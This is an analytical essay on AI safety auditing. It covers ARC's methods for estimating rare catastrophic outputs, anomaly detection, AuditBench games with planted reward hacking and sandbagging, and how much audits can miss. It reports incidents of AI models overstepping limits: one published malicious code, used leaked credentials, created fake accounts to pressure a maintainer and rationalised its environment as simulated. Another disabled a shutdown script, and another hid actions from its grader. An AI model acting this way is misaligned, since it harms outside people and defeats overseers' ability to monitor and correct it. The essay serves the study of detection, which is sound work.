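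For networks of a fixed depth whose neurons apply polynomial functions, the method can provably reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the number of neurons in a layer. In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer and the more common ReLU function, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its time on other steps, so the savings in running time are smaller.

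The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues made the network output 1 only when a value crossed a high threshold, then gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives, including a guess of zero, down to roughly one in 50 million. So estimates can be accurate for events much too rare to sample, at least when the weights are random.

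Training may make a network dangerous as well as useful. Wu and colleagues took a first step toward handling trained networks by using their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method is reliable only for random weights and the small network's weights soon stopped being random.

In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained and the hidden layer is very wide. The method for random networks does not work here because it assumes that complicated relationships between neurons are small enough to ignore, and training can make them large. ARC's alternative stores a description of these relationships in the explanation. ARC believed it could learn this description during training, but was still looking for an efficient way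 to calculate the answer from it.

Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as a key open problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of the step that turns structure learned in training into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Flagging an unfamiliar cause

An explanation could also help catch individual failures. Mechanistic anomaly detection would explain why a model's outputs normally look good, then flag any output that looks good for a different reason. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that is monitored by cameras. Normally the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is in the vault. If the AI tampered with the cameras, they would show the same picture for a different reason.

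The explanation has to cover only the normal cause, so nobody has to list all the ways to fool a camera, and the dangerous causes could stay in the unexplained remainder. In the door network, the door normally opens because unit 1 is active and unit 2 is not. When someone uses a card with code 7291 and a wrong PIN, the door opens although unit 1 is inactive. A detector could flag this even if nobody had looked at unit 3.

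The door example also shows why it is hard to say what counts as a different reason. Units 4 and 5 are active on half of all inputs and always cancel each other out, so a detector that reacted to any unexplained activity would raise an alarm half the time. If an authorized person uses a card with code 7291 outside lockdown, unit 1 is enough to open the door, but unit 3 also pushes toward opening it, so it is unclear whether the door opens for the normal reason. A general-purpose model would constantly be used in new but harmless situations, and a detector that flagged them all would be useless.

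The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also like to train models to avoid both catastrophes and anomalies. But ARC says that nobody has yet turned the idea of anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold while the group tries to explain why models perform well.

### The odds of success

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, describes its program as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have almost always eventually explained surprising results. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network to behave that way. He thinks this is less likely than not.

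He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically for models trained on real data. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover. If the program is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Given the 10% estimate, a developer should not plan a safety case around these methods, although simpler versions could be useful sooner.

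David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025, is more pessimistic. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. His greatest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation can only take this as a given fact about the training data. But an explanation that takes too many facts as given might include "the model behaves well when asked to", which could hide a deceptive plan. If it takes too few as given, the search for explanations could waste enormous effort, for example on deriving the theory of gravity because the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, even if nothing in the model connects the two.

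ARC's reply in 2026 is to separate the data from the computation. It would learn facts about the data by observation and explain everything the model computes from them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* justifies this by pointing out that training has heavily optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature to do so. ARC would also prefer the facts it learns by observation to be simple. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, but "the model behaves well when asked to" is about as complicated as the model, so ARC should try to explain it.

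This answer is much clearer than the one ARC had when Matolcsi left, but it commits the group to explaining everything a model computes. The assumption about nature is also less reliable for text written by attackers or other AI systems, which may well be meant to fool someone. ARC says it has spent very little time on real data so far.

Another concern about the program is that the error in an estimate could be larger than a tiny catastrophe rate. If the true rate is 10⁻¹² and the estimate may be off by 10⁻⁹, the estimate cannot distinguish the model from one that never fails. The results for random networks are mildly reassuring, because the errors shrank along with the probabilities over a fairly wide range. It is unknown whether they would do so in a trained network.

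### A test with known failure rates

Researchers could test the approach on trained networks whose rare failures they had designed. Suppose each network reads a string of random digits and controls three warning signals, and a catastrophe means all three are on at once. In half of the networks, each signal responds to its own three-digit code at its own place in the string, so each signal is on for one string in 1,000 and a catastrophe happens for one in a billion. In the other half, a shared six-digit code also turns on all three signals, which raises the catastrophe rate to about one in a million but makes each signal only 0.1% more common.

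The researchers would train the signals on separate examples, so that no example showed a catastrophe. They could still measure the true rates, because they would know which codes to try. The estimator would receive the weights and a record of the training, but its computing time would be limited to that of 65,000 runs of the network. Random sampling with that budget would miss the catastrophes in the linked networks about 94% of the time.

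An estimator that gave roughly one in a billion for the separate networks and one in a million for the linked ones would have detected the kind of dependence that makes these estimates dangerous. It should also do better than a search for bad inputs with the same budget, including when the shared trigger is something like a hash that no search can find. If it kept succeeding as the networks gained layers and learned links that nobody had planted, a developer would have good reason to use such estimates for failure rates too low to measure by testing. If it gave one in a billion for both groups, its success on random networks would be no reason to trust it in a safety case.

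## Do partial explanations find misbehavior in practice?

Proofs and structural estimates cannot yet cover the language models that companies release, so developers who examine a model's internals mostly do so to search directly for misbehavior. The incremental view requires figures for how often these searches catch models that misbehave and how often they wrongly flag models that don't.

### Looking for a planted secret

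Researchers can measure the detection rate with an auditing game, in which auditors look for a flaw that others have trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers want, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In the other, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who had access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify them.

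People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each game without knowing the answer. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One copy subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Some copies learned their behavior from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that also penalized confessions. Combining each behavior with both ways of teaching it and both ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

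The auditor could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Five of the tools used the model's internals. They were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a method that turns a middle layer's activity into predicted words, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. On average, these tools helped with only one of the four types of model:

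| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | Stricter | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Much of this is due to one tool, steering models towards honesty. It cut the auditor's overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have and sent the auditor after false leads. Judging by the published averages, the other four internal tools together raised success by about three points over chat alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, which fits the DeepMind team's earlier finding that detectors built from autoencoder features mostly did no better on unfamiliar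 inputs.

The best tools did not use the model's internals. In one, a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, and the auditor read the continuations. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools, which had the audited model write the user's next message or continue a reply someone else had begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

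These averages would matter less if the internal tools found behaviors that the best prompting tool missed, but neither of the following examples shows this. A sparse autoencoder helped on one model that was biased against AI regulation. Its features pointed the auditor towards questions about AI policy, and the auditor succeeded in eight of 16 runs, compared with one when it used chat. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs. On the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, while having the model write the user's messages led to success in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Taylor and colleagues' game is more encouraging for internal tools, because there the inputs and outputs were not enough.

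An auditor can also fail to use a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder picked up relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A detection rate therefore depends on the auditor as well as the tool. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable auditor might do much better with the same tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool is packaged may matter less as auditors improve.

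### Why these are not yet detection rates

The calculation from the incremental view requires a detection rate, but a developer who does not know which type a new model resembles does not know which of these figures to use. If an audit wrongly flags 5% of sound models and catches 86.6% of misaligned ones, as the best prompting tool did on the easiest type of model, a clean result lowers a 10% probability of misalignment to about 1.5%. If it catches 22.2%, the average over all the tools on the hardest type, the probability falls only to about 8.3%.

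The benchmark also can't fully support this calculation. The auditor was told to identify a planted behavior, and every model had one, so it never had to decide whether anything was wrong, which is the first step in a real audit. Without any models that lack planted behaviors, the benchmark also can't measure false alarms, and the honesty steering results suggest that some internal tools would produce many. Allowing ten guesses makes success even easier. On the other hand, an auditor may notice that something is wrong without being able to name it, which would count as a failure in the benchmark but could be enough to delay a release.

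Planted behaviors may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models received narrow extra training, which earlier work found to change a small and interpretable part of a model's internal activity. Simple tools could sometimes recover the topic of the training documents. Misbehavior that develops over long and varied training could be spread much more widely. The differences between the four types of model are evidence that this concern is serious, since two ways of planting the same behavior led to very different success rates.

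Internal tools have another limit, which would apply even if planted and natural misbehavior looked the same. Most of them read a model's activity while it processes a particular input, and a behavior that appears only when the model writes a certain kind of program may leave no trace in a conversation about something else. In AuditBench, the autoencoders and activation oracles used activity from 50 generic prompts. Auditors who look inside the model still have to choose inputs well, just like those who only read its answers.

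### Was the model lying or mistaken?

Testing a deception detector requires cases in which researchers know what the model believed. In an auditing game, researchers know some of this from how the model was trained. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models often described their hidden behavior when asked, which suggests that they later withheld information they had. Outside such games, a false statement could be a lie, an honest mistake or something in between.

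Anthropic faced this problem after its models broke into real computer systems in 2026. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as part of the simulation.

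Anthropic at first accepted this description, saying in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew the claim and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

Much of the evidence against the first account came from the model's behavior. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It answered yes in 27% of cases when they described the question as a private note and in 13% when they did not. When they asked why it was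 continuing after it had acknowledged some chance of harm, it retracted that answer 56% of the time. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This may not follow, because a model might have no settled belief to report, and the wording of a question can change its answer.

The researchers then examined the model's internal activity with two tools. The first compared it with the activity that usually comes before particular words. Activity typical of words like "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The second tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activity into short texts. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the translation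 indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility.

Anthropic describes these results as inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because the translations can contain invented details, and a reading of "this is real" could represent the evidence presented to the model rather than its conclusion about that evidence. Interpreting the 19% also requires knowing how often the tool gives the same reading when the environment is simulated. If it did so 15% of the time, the 19% would be very weak evidence.

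The researchers did make such a comparison for another sign. They asked an internal research model, which had broken into outside systems during a similar exercise, whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of 300 responses, the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on with the task anyway. In ten of those 210, the translations contained a stable sign of rationalization, such as building a justification for continuing. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right kind of check, but it needs a large comparison group, because a sign that appears in 5% of responses would be missing from a group of 15 about half the time by chance.

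The clearest evidence about causes came from editing the transcript and rerunning the model. The researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the point where the model committed to publishing the package. The model then wrote that its target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from taking its original route to PyPI. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier. This suggests that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

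These experiments intervene on the text and require no explanation of the model's internals. Even without the internal evidence, Anthropic would have had good grounds for its main conclusions, that the model reasoned in a biased way and was reckless. Anthropic places the most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers because researchers have the most experience with them. A reliable internal test would still be valuable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. An internal sign that the environment was real might have alerted a monitor, if researchers knew how often that sign was wrong.

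### A second incident and an outside investigation

Mythos 5 also took harmful actions in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organizations. This time the internet access was deliberate. In the most serious case, described in AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

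AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and examined what the model did, how it reasoned and how it answered questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which lets a developer act on the behavior without first finding out what the model believed.

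The two investigations left open why newer Claude models behaved better in this kind of test, and internal evidence could help to answer that. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. The two explanations imply very different behavior in real use. Steering could help to separate them, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the newer models began to attack when researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness, better training would be a less convincing explanation, although researchers would also need to check the side effects of steering.

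Investigators do not always need internal evidence to explain misbehavior. Google DeepMind's researchers needed only the model's written reasoning and a changed prompt to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script. Internal evidence is more useful when the written reasoning may be misleading, as it was for Mythos 5.

### What system cards use internal evidence for

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety test results. In Anthropic's cards, internal evidence has mostly supported existence claims. For Claude Mythos Preview, IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found that features related to concealment and manipulation were active while the model was breaking rules. In one training episode, the model worked out internally how to hide its actions from the system grading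 it, but left this out of its written reasoning. *Section 4a*, a summary of the same card, adds that such signs regularly appeared even when the written reasoning gave no hint of them. A test of outputs alone would probably have missed these findings, and they are useful however much of the model remains unexplained.

In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware that these actions broke the rules. That evidence made it harder to excuse the behavior as a misunderstanding. But Anthropic also rated the model's overall behavior as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Its pre-release audit had correctly identified recklessness, but after the incidents Anthropic said that the audit had given no warning of misalignment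 this severe.

The misbehavior was missed largely because Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. When the researchers later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Misbehavior that common is easy to detect with the right test. Reading the model's internal activity on other inputs might have revealed a general tendency to rationalize, but there is no evidence yet that it would have predicted these attacks.

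Anthropic used internal evidence to judge its tests of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the automated audit, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. In total, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic's card for the model gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed its behavior.

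This is a good objection, because awareness of being tested could make a model behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5's awareness made it look safer than it was. Mythos 5 treated the idea that it was in a simulation as permission to continue, so a model like it might behave worse in tests than in settings it recognized as real. Given the 43% figure, much of the audit may be unrepresentative, but a developer cannot correct for this without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

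Discarding the affected transcripts would not solve the problem, because the remaining transcripts are not a random sample. Suppose an audit finds no misbehavior in 1,000 transcripts. By the rule of three, the rate of misbehavior on similar inputs is below 0.3%. Discarding 430 transcripts raises that limit to only about 0.5%, but the remaining 570 may be the easy cases, in which the model faced no decision that would interest an evaluator.

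Claims that a problem is absent appear more clearly in Anthropic's general risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the current models' specific training, and the alignment assessment of those models. These claims are not fully independent, because two of them would be wrong if tests had missed the same kind of misalignment in both the earlier and the current models.

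The report is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, claiming that the expected harm from it is low. This caution makes sense because such misalignment may be absent from every transcript the auditors read, whereas misalignment that affects a model almost everywhere should leave signs on almost any input, so even a limited search has a fair chance of finding it. The report's limitations include forms of context-dependent misalignment that are harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

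Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and gives the incidents as the reason. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the next version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk remains low, but says that marginal judgments of this kind ultimately depend on "vibes". Without measured miss rates, they probably can't depend on much else.

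### How much a search can miss

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows that finding nothing is weak evidence when the miss rate is unknown. The company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan had omitted other transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else of similar severity.

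The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But with only four incidents to find, its detection rate could still be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. That figure also assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to spot as known ones, and the researchers already knew what the known ones looked like when they designed the search. A much better check would be to hide several hundred realistic incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Audits of a model's internals need the same kind of check, but it is much harder to hide a realistic flaw in a model than an incident among transcripts.

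### An experiment on clean audits

An experiment to measure the value of a clean audit would have to include sound models and some flaws that nobody planted on purpose. One group could train 200 models with a concerning behavior and 200 without one. Half of the flawed models would be trained directly to show the behavior, as in AuditBench. The other half would develop it during long training on varied tasks, some of which accidentally rewarded cheating or recklessness. The sound models would be trained for just as long, with the faulty rewards corrected, so that auditors could not identify the flawed models by their extra training alone. An internal audit has to catch the flawed models that a standard behavioral audit misses, so the group would keep only flawed models that had passed a behavioral audit and train replacements for the rest.

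Auditors would receive the models in random order, without knowing how many had flaws. Some would have access only to inputs and outputs, while others could also examine the internals. Both groups would have the same amount of time and computing power. For each model, auditors would state the probability that something was wrong before trying to identify it. The experiment could also include older models whose misbehavior was discovered only after release. AI auditors trained before the misbehavior was reported could examine these models without knowing the answer.

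The results for the 100 models with unplanned flaws would matter most. If auditors with internal access missed only four of them, developers could be 95% confident that the miss rate for such models was below about 9%. If those auditors also wrongly flagged no more than a tenth of the sound models, a clean audit would cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of about ten. If auditors with internal access missed as many flawed models as those without it, a developer who had already run good behavioral tests would gain little from a clean internal audit. If they caught most of the planted flaws but few of the unplanned ones, success rates from benchmarks like AuditBench would be a poor guide to how well audits work on the models developers release.
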